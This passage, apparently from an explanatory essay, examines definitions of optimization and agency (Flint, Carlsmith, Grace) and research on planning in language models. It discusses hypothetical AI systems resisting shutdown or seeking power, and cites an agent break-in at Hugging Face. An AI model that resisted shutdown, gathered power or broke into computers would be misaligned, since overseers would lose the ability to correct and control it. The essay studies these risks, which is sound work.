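| Above about 22.4 | It swings further out each time; a start at 23 goes to about −25.5, then 40.5 |

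The program is still an optimizing system by Flint's definition, since a wide range of starting estimates lead to the same number. But the basin has edges, as he said all basins do. A disturbance that pushes the estimate past an edge sends it to the other root or towards infinity.

### The ball, the robot and the tree

A ball in a valley is also an optimizing system. It ends up at the bottom wherever on the slopes it starts, even if something nudges it as it rolls. Flint accepted this result and used three measures to describe how the ball differs from more impressive systems.

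The first measure, robustness, is how many kinds of disturbance the system can withstand, and how large they can be. The ball still reaches the bottom if its position or speed changes, but a fence across the slope will stop it. If the system also includes a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, the robot can lift the ball over the fence. Flint therefore treats optimization as a matter of degree, with the ball alone near the weak end.

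Duality is how clearly we can separate the part that does the optimizing from the part it acts on. The robot and the ball separate easily. This also makes the system fragile in a new way, because changing a single bit of the robot's memory might disable it, while few changes that small would stop a ball from rolling. A tree grows to full size from a seed or a sapling, and can sprout again even if someone cuts it off at the base of the trunk, but we can't separate it into these two parts. Every cell has a copy of the tree's DNA, and the DNA does nothing without the cell's machinery, so we can't single out the DNA as the optimizer.

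The third measure is retargetability, or whether a microscopic change could give the system a different target that it would reach just as well. Reversing one sign in the robot's code might make it carry the ball to the highest point instead. No tiny change will make a lone ball roll somewhere else. The tree is in between, because changing the shape of its leaves would require editing the genes in all of its cells.

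Flint's contrasting case is a set of balls bouncing around a billiard table. If someone moves one of them, they all come to rest in a different arrangement, so they have no target that they reach despite disturbances. But an engineer at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory pointed out that without friction, the balls would keep moving until nearly all of them had dropped into pockets. If friction counts as an outside disturbance, the table is a system that moves toward that outcome until friction stops it early. Whether the table counts as an optimizer therefore depends on where we draw the system's boundary.

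The universe as a whole raises a similar problem, because it is moving towards maximum disorder and so might seem to be the largest optimizing system of all. Flint said it isn't one, or is at most an extremely weak one, because almost every possible arrangement of matter is already close to maximum disorder. The target set is therefore nearly as large as the basin. But the engineer thought that a system able to get nearly everything into its target set should count as strong.

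### Flint's answers to Filan

The cap does not meet Flint's definition because its target set is no smaller than its basin. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there. If someone moves a molecule of water outside, the cap does not bring it back.

The engineer noticed that the comparison of sizes depends on which arrangements we include, and we could equally include those with some water outside in the basin. The test is whether that water would return to the bottle. If the room were sealed and the cap let molecules in but not out, all the water would eventually end up in the bottle, and the bottle, cap and room would together be an optimizing system.

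Requiring the target set to be smaller than the basin can also exclude too much. One reader imagined a highly capable AI whose only goal is to keep a chess set in a particular position for as long as possible, and which drops that goal once anyone disturbs the pieces. Its target set is the same as its basin, like the cap's. Yet this AI would have good reason to gain power, to keep people away from the board. We could redescribe the target as a world with no threats to the chess set, but we would think of that description only after we knew what the AI was doing.

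As for the liver, Flint agreed that a person earning money, together with the economy, is an optimizing system, but he denied that "is the liver the optimizer?" has an answer. It is like asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. Filan replied that he had asked only whether his liver optimizes his income. It does not, he said, though it clearly optimizes other things, such as keeping the body's chemistry stable. Flint's definition might give this answer if we took the liver and the blood as the whole system, since that system returns to a healthy balance after a disturbance and does not include a bank account.

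Filan thought that Flint's definition also gives the right result for the Go game, at least against a weaker opponent. The whole room tends towards a win for his side, but with Shin there it would do so even if Filan fell asleep, so we can't use the definition to show that Filan in particular is trying to win.

### Can anyone check it from the code?

Filan wanted a definition based on a system's mechanism, but Flint's is based on how the system changes over time. The difference hardly matters for the square-root program, because we can find its basin from the code with some algebra. Nobody can do the same for a large neural network. Much of the relevant system also lies outside the code, in the world the network acts on. Someone would have to run the network in its surroundings, disturb things and watch what happened, which is what Filan hoped to avoid. Flint's definition also misses some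 programs that plainly optimize. One commenter described a program that finds the lowest point of a curve by solving an equation in a single step, so it has no series of estimates to disturb.

Shah thought Flint's definition was better than earlier attempts and suggested a way to apply it to a single program. Under his proposal, a program is an optimizing AI if adding it to some environment turns the whole into an optimizing system for an interesting task. He saw that this wrongly includes accounting software, which together with a human user forms an optimizing system for correct accounts, so he suggested requiring that the system also withstand changes in what the human does. But the test still compares the world with and without the program, so the Go example is a problem again. If Shin is in the room and ready to play, the room already tends towards a win, so adding Filan doesn't turn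 it into a system that does.

Flint accepted that a black hole swallowing a galaxy meets his definition, and said he didn't yet have a good account of agency. A forest fire is a similar test. One reviewer thought learning was missing, since an agent can steer many different worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in.

Robustness is the part of Flint's account most relevant to the instrumental argument, because switching a system off is also a disturbance. The robot in the valley can get past a fence, but it may be unable to withstand someone cutting its wires. Shah expected AI systems to withstand more kinds of disturbance as they became more general, possibly including people's attempts to turn them off.

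## The forest fire, and Carlsmith's line between "trying" and planning

A forest fire can also survive some attempts to stop it. If firefighters put out one side of a large fire, the other sides keep burning, and the wind can carry embers over a barrier that would have stopped a rolling ball. But few people would say the fire wants to burn the forest down.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote in a footnote to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) that Katja Grace often uses fires as an example of something that isn't an agent but meets many proposed definitions of one, for instance because a fire tends to bring about a certain type of outcome fairly robustly. People know the example through this footnote, since Grace's own articles on goal-directedness don't include it. But in her 2021 article on coherence, Grace remarked that the definition of "agent" is unclear, and compared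 it to a tendency, which fires have, to favour some outcomes over others across a range of circumstances.

### Is a fire an optimizing system?

Carlsmith didn't go through the definitions one by one, and neither he nor Flint made the comparison that follows. The fire meets Flint's definition if it reaches a small set of target states from many starting states, despite disturbances.

Suppose a dry forest has 1,000 trees and lightning sets one alight. Whichever tree burns first, the forest ends up as burnt trunks with nothing left to burn. Putting out one front only delays this, because the other fronts reach the same trees later. Like every basin of attraction, this one has edges. Heavy rain or a wide enough firebreak would save the remaining trees.

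The fire withstands more kinds of disturbance than the ball in the valley does, but giving the fire a new target is no easier. Moving a spark changes the order in which the trees burn, but no tiny change would make the fire burn only the oaks.

Whether the target set is small depends on how we count. If we describe each tree only as burnt or unburnt, a forest of 1,000 trees has 2 to the power of 1,000 possible states, and every tree is burnt in just one of them. If we count arrangements of atoms, the target set is large, because the atoms of a tree can form ash, smoke and gas in vastly more ways than they can form a tree. Flint excluded the universe for this reason. By this count, burnt states make up nearly all of the fire's basin, so the fire is at most a very weak optimizing system.

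But counting atoms would also exclude the ball, which Flint includes. As the ball comes to rest, its motion turns into heat, and the atoms in the ground can share that energy in far more ways than the ball can hold it as motion. Flint's result for the ball depends on describing the valley only by the ball's position. If that is allowed, we can also describe the forest tree by tree, and then the fire qualifies.

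Flint could accept this, because *The ground of optimization* treats only some optimizing systems as goal-directed agents. A robot with the goal of moving a ball is one of them. A tree is an optimizing system but not a goal-directed agent, and the same is true of the fire. Anyone looking for systems that might seek power therefore needs a further condition, and Carlsmith proposed one.

### What Carlsmith means by planning

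Carlsmith's report examines the argument that AI systems could permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He put the chance of this at about 5% in April 2021, and raised it to more than 10% a year later. His argument concerns systems that do what he called agentic planning, meaning they use models of the world to plan how to reach their objectives, and then carry out the plans. He tried not to rely on the idea of maximizing a utility function.

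His main example is a kind of human thinking, such as planning a trip from New York to San Francisco and then taking it, or working out the safest way to cut down a tree before doing so. We usually think of this as having two parts:

- (a) using a model of the world that represents how possible actions lead to outcomes;
- (b) selecting actions whose outcomes rate highly by some set of criteria.

For example, a traveller knows that a flight takes hours and a train takes days, and wants to arrive in time for a wedding on Saturday. We can predict that she will fly. We can also predict that if the airline cancels her flight, she will look for another one, perhaps to a different airport nearby, even if she has never done that before.

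Much of what people do doesn't involve planning. Carlsmith's example is pulling your hand away from a hot stove, which is more like a reflex. But he warned that the distinction can blur, because all complex thinking consists of many simpler steps. So finding simple if-then rules inside a system doesn't show that it isn't planning.

Carlsmith only required a system to do something close enough to (a) and (b) to justify the same kind of predictions about its behaviour. He didn't require any particular procedure, because people dispute whether even humans really do (a) and (b).

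This makes his definition looser than some others. Hubinger and colleagues required an optimizer to represent its objective explicitly, but Carlsmith didn't. The system needn't maximize expected utility either, so it doesn't matter whether a utility function can be written to fit its behaviour. Its objectives can be complicated or short-term, and they can change with the circumstances. It might plan only some of the time, or only after someone gives it a task. It can be made up of many parts that don't plan individually. Carlsmith allowed that it might be hard to tell whether a system is planning, so his definition doesn't provide the check on a program's code that Filan wanted.

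### Which systems plan?

By this standard, thermostats, bottle caps, forest fires, balls rolling down hills and randomly twitching robots don't plan. None of them does anything close to using a model of the world to pursue the outcomes it causes. MuZero does plan, because it learns a model of a game, such as chess or Go, and uses the model to choose its moves. Carlsmith also counted the game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero as planners, along with, as far as he knew, various self-driving cars.

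AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, carries out complex, flexible strategies over long periods, but Carlsmith was unsure whether it did anything close to representing the long-term consequences of its actions. He also thought that a language model like GPT-3, which learned to predict text written by people, might plan as it produced its output, but that the output alone might not show this.

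A language model given the opening words of an excellent business plan may write a good one, but it counts as an agentic planner only if it produces the text in order to promote some objective. In a later essay, Carlsmith separated the ability to plan from behaviour that a plan drives. He thought a language model could have the first without the second, because it doesn't choose the words of the business plan by predicting their effects and comparing them with the alternatives.

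### Why planning matters

Carlsmith emphasized planning partly because of how people talk. We might say that a microwave is "trying" to warm our food or that a thermostat is "trying" to keep the house at a certain temperature, but we are less tempted to say that they are planning to.

The instrumental argument gives a better reason for the distinction than ordinary speech, which can't settle what is dangerous. Suppose an AI is working on a research project and someone is about to switch it off. The argument predicts that the AI will resist if it represents the shutdown as leaving the project unfinished, rates that outcome below a finished project, and chooses an action because it would prevent the shutdown. If a system lacks either a model of the world or a way to compare outcomes, the argument gives no reason to expect it to resist. A fire has neither. An ember crosses a firebreak because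 the wind blows it there, and it would have landed in the same place if nobody had dug the firebreak.

Carlsmith made the same point about nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up and contain but isn't trying to spread or to avoid being cleaned up. A capable AI that sought power would work against attempts to stop it. Carlsmith granted that pathogens and computer viruses are closer to such an AI because they are optimized to copy themselves, but he said they still lack the relevant kind of agency and intelligence.

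An AI that doesn't seek power can also do a lot of harm, but only as much as its existing power allows, and it won't try to keep that power when people intervene. Carlsmith therefore found it much harder to see why people would fail to notice and correct the problem before it became an existential catastrophe.

Planning alone isn't enough for the argument either, since AlphaGo plans and nobody expects it to resist shutdown. Carlsmith added a second condition, strategic awareness, which requires the models a system plans with to represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would happen if it gained or kept power over people and the real world. Roughly, the system should be able to use those models to predict what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off, about as well as a human could.

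AlphaGo fails this condition because its model covers only the Go board. Carlsmith thought self-driving cars failed it too. As he understood it, they combined a fairly crude map for planning routes with short-term predictions about traffic.

Grace (2026), in *AI*, drew a similar contrast between tools that think and "guys", her term for things, including dogs, that have their own goals and act in the world to pursue them. The tools probably have no agenda, don't understand the world richly enough to act in it and can't act independently.

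### How close to planning is close enough?

Carlsmith's standard resembles Dennett's, because both depend on whether a certain way of thinking about a system predicts what it does. The thermostat therefore seems to meet the standard after all, since we can predict that it will turn on the boiler in a cold room by imagining that it knows boilers warm rooms and prefers a warmer one.

The prediction fails if we change the thermostat's circumstances. Suppose an electrician mistakenly connects it to an air conditioner. A system that planned how to warm the room, using a model of what its actions cause, would notice that the machine made the room colder and stop using it. The thermostat would leave the air conditioner running as the room fell further below the temperature at which it switches the machine off.

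AlphaGo also does nothing useful outside the situations it was built for. But within a game of Go it constantly faces new positions, and we can expect it to choose moves that lead towards a win. So the result depends on how wide a range of circumstances the predictions have to cover, which Carlsmith didn't specify. This vagueness doesn't matter much for thermostats and Go programs, because neither models how power would help it, but it matters more for a system that people have observed only in familiar situations.

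In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) imagined a machine made entirely of rules such as "if body is in hallway, move North". With enough rules, it could reliably tidy a house. Someone watching it there might think it was planning, but it doesn't search for ways to make the house tidy, so we shouldn't expect it to find new ways in unfamiliar circumstances. Grace called such systems "weak pseudo-agents".

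Grace placed them on a spectrum that begins with a thermostat. A thermostat that intelligently controls the windows is further along. An example near the other end is a system that would upgrade the house, buy research and build a vast mining empire, all to keep the room at 68 degrees. Grace wasn't convinced that economic pressure would push AI to that end. Employers, for example, often prefer people who predictably follow rules to people who try to help the company in unforeseen ways.

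A system made of rules could still be hard to switch off. Suppose the tidying machine also had the rule "if someone reaches for the plug, roll away", perhaps because its designer wanted to protect it from children. It would resist being unplugged without making any plan. But the rule wouldn't help if its owner cut the power at the fuse box. A planner with a good enough model of the house might have prepared for that.

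Carlsmith was open to the possibility of restating the instrumental argument without referring to objectives or planning, as a claim about how training affects an AI's behaviour in new situations. But he thought the argument was strongest if it assumed that something like planning would develop.

### Clean and messy goals

Carlsmith also said that unclear concepts in this area were among the most likely ways for his argument to mislead. His later *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness* describes two ways an AI might have goals. In the clean case, one part of the system contains the goal, and the rest uses its knowledge and reasoning to pursue it. Changing the goal would redirect the whole system, much as a tiny change redirects Flint's robot. In the messy case, the system's behaviour comes from a tangle of habits, impulses and rules of thumb, and its goals are hard to separate from its beliefs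 and abilities.

He thought humans were somewhere in between. People can work out how to do a task they have never done before, but they also take a cookie as they walk past the jar, without having wanted one beforehand or decided to take it. A bond trader with the right instincts will often do better than one who has to reason about every trade, even though those instincts would fail in another market. So having to act quickly in a narrow range of situations favours rules of thumb, while having to adapt to many different situations favours explicit reasoning.

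Carlsmith also imagined two equally intelligent and fit people applying for a job on a factory farm. One loves the work and doesn't care about the animals. The other is an animal rights advocate who wants to give the wages to animal charities. The advocate would probably do the job worse, despite trying hard, because horror at the animals' treatment would get in the way. We can't predict this if we assume the two applicants have the same abilities and just use them for different goals.

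A messy system might have no distinct model for (a) and no distinct criteria for (b), so we could judge whether it is close enough to planning only from its behaviour. Messiness doesn't make a system safe, since humans are messy and some seek power, but it does make predictions about the system's behaviour in unfamiliar situations less certain. Carlsmith described a sceptic who says only that an AI reliably gets high reward in training, and refuses to predict that its behaviour elsewhere will serve any single goal. The instrumental argument needs a stronger prediction than this sceptic will make, and Carlsmith didn't claim to have shown that such a prediction is justified.

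### Evidence from language models

Researchers have since looked for planning inside language models. *Where's the Plan?* uses "latent planning" to mean planning in a model's internal activity rather than in the reasoning it writes out. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) proposed a strict test for it. Some feature of the model's internal activity must represent a word that the model will write later and influence whether that word appears.

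The second requirement matters because a model can contain information it doesn't use. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) makes the same distinction and discusses earlier evidence about where models hold their plans. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the plan seemed to move to the line break, while in most open models of up to 30 billion parameters it stayed at the last word. How far ahead a model plans also depends on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models working with an artificial grammar mainly prepared for the next few words, while models finding paths held more information about later steps.

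Choosing one word to suit a later one is still very different from planning a trip. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to planning a trip in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square one step at a time. The grids in the main tests ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open spaces to mazes. The model chose fewer optimal moves on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to incidental features of the map.

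The researchers then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. This is a simple case of instrumental reasoning, because the key was useful only for opening the door. But when they removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In another test, the grid had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs and reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% on the same grids without a key.

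Keys seem to have attracted the model even when they didn't help it reach the goal. The instructions explained what keys were, which might have made them seem important. Someone who had seen only the grids with locked doors would have thought the model had a cleaner goal than it did.

Arghal and colleagues also trained programs called probes to read information from the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map showing the model's position and the goal, as well as plans for several moves. The model's actions broadly matched this information. Its internal activity contained more about later moves before it reasoned in writing, and more about the next move afterwards. This is some evidence for (a), but a probe alone can't show that the model uses the information to choose its moves.

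A model can also fail at a task because it doesn't make full use of its abilities. To measure this, *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) used subtasks to estimate what each model could do, then tested how fully the model used those abilities in a larger task. Most of the models, which came from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, didn't use their abilities fully, especially when they had to gather information.

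These results are a poor guide to the limits of the best agents in late 2026, which are far more capable than GPT-OSS-20B, a small model from 2025.

In his later essay, Carlsmith judged that AI agents already met several of the conditions for seeking power, at least weakly. They could plan, their plans drove their behaviour, they carried them out consistently enough, and they aimed at outcomes in the world. He found it harder to tell whether they ever considered plans for seizing power, or whether their goals extended far enough into the future for power to be useful. For example, an agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task might not have time to break into other computers and use them.

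Today's coding agents seem to pass Carlsmith's 2021 test for planning. An agent may list the steps needed to fix a program, carry them out, and change the list when a test fails. We can predict much of what it does by asking what would make the program work. The language model inside the agent might not count as a planner by itself, but the whole agent can, because he allowed planners to consist of parts that don't plan.

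Strategic awareness is harder to establish. Current language models can explain what an AI could do with more computing power, or what might happen if it tried to prevent its own shutdown. But Carlsmith also required a system to use this knowledge when it makes plans, and answering a question well doesn't show that it does. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is stronger evidence, since an agent would struggle to break in without some understanding of what access to other computers makes possible.
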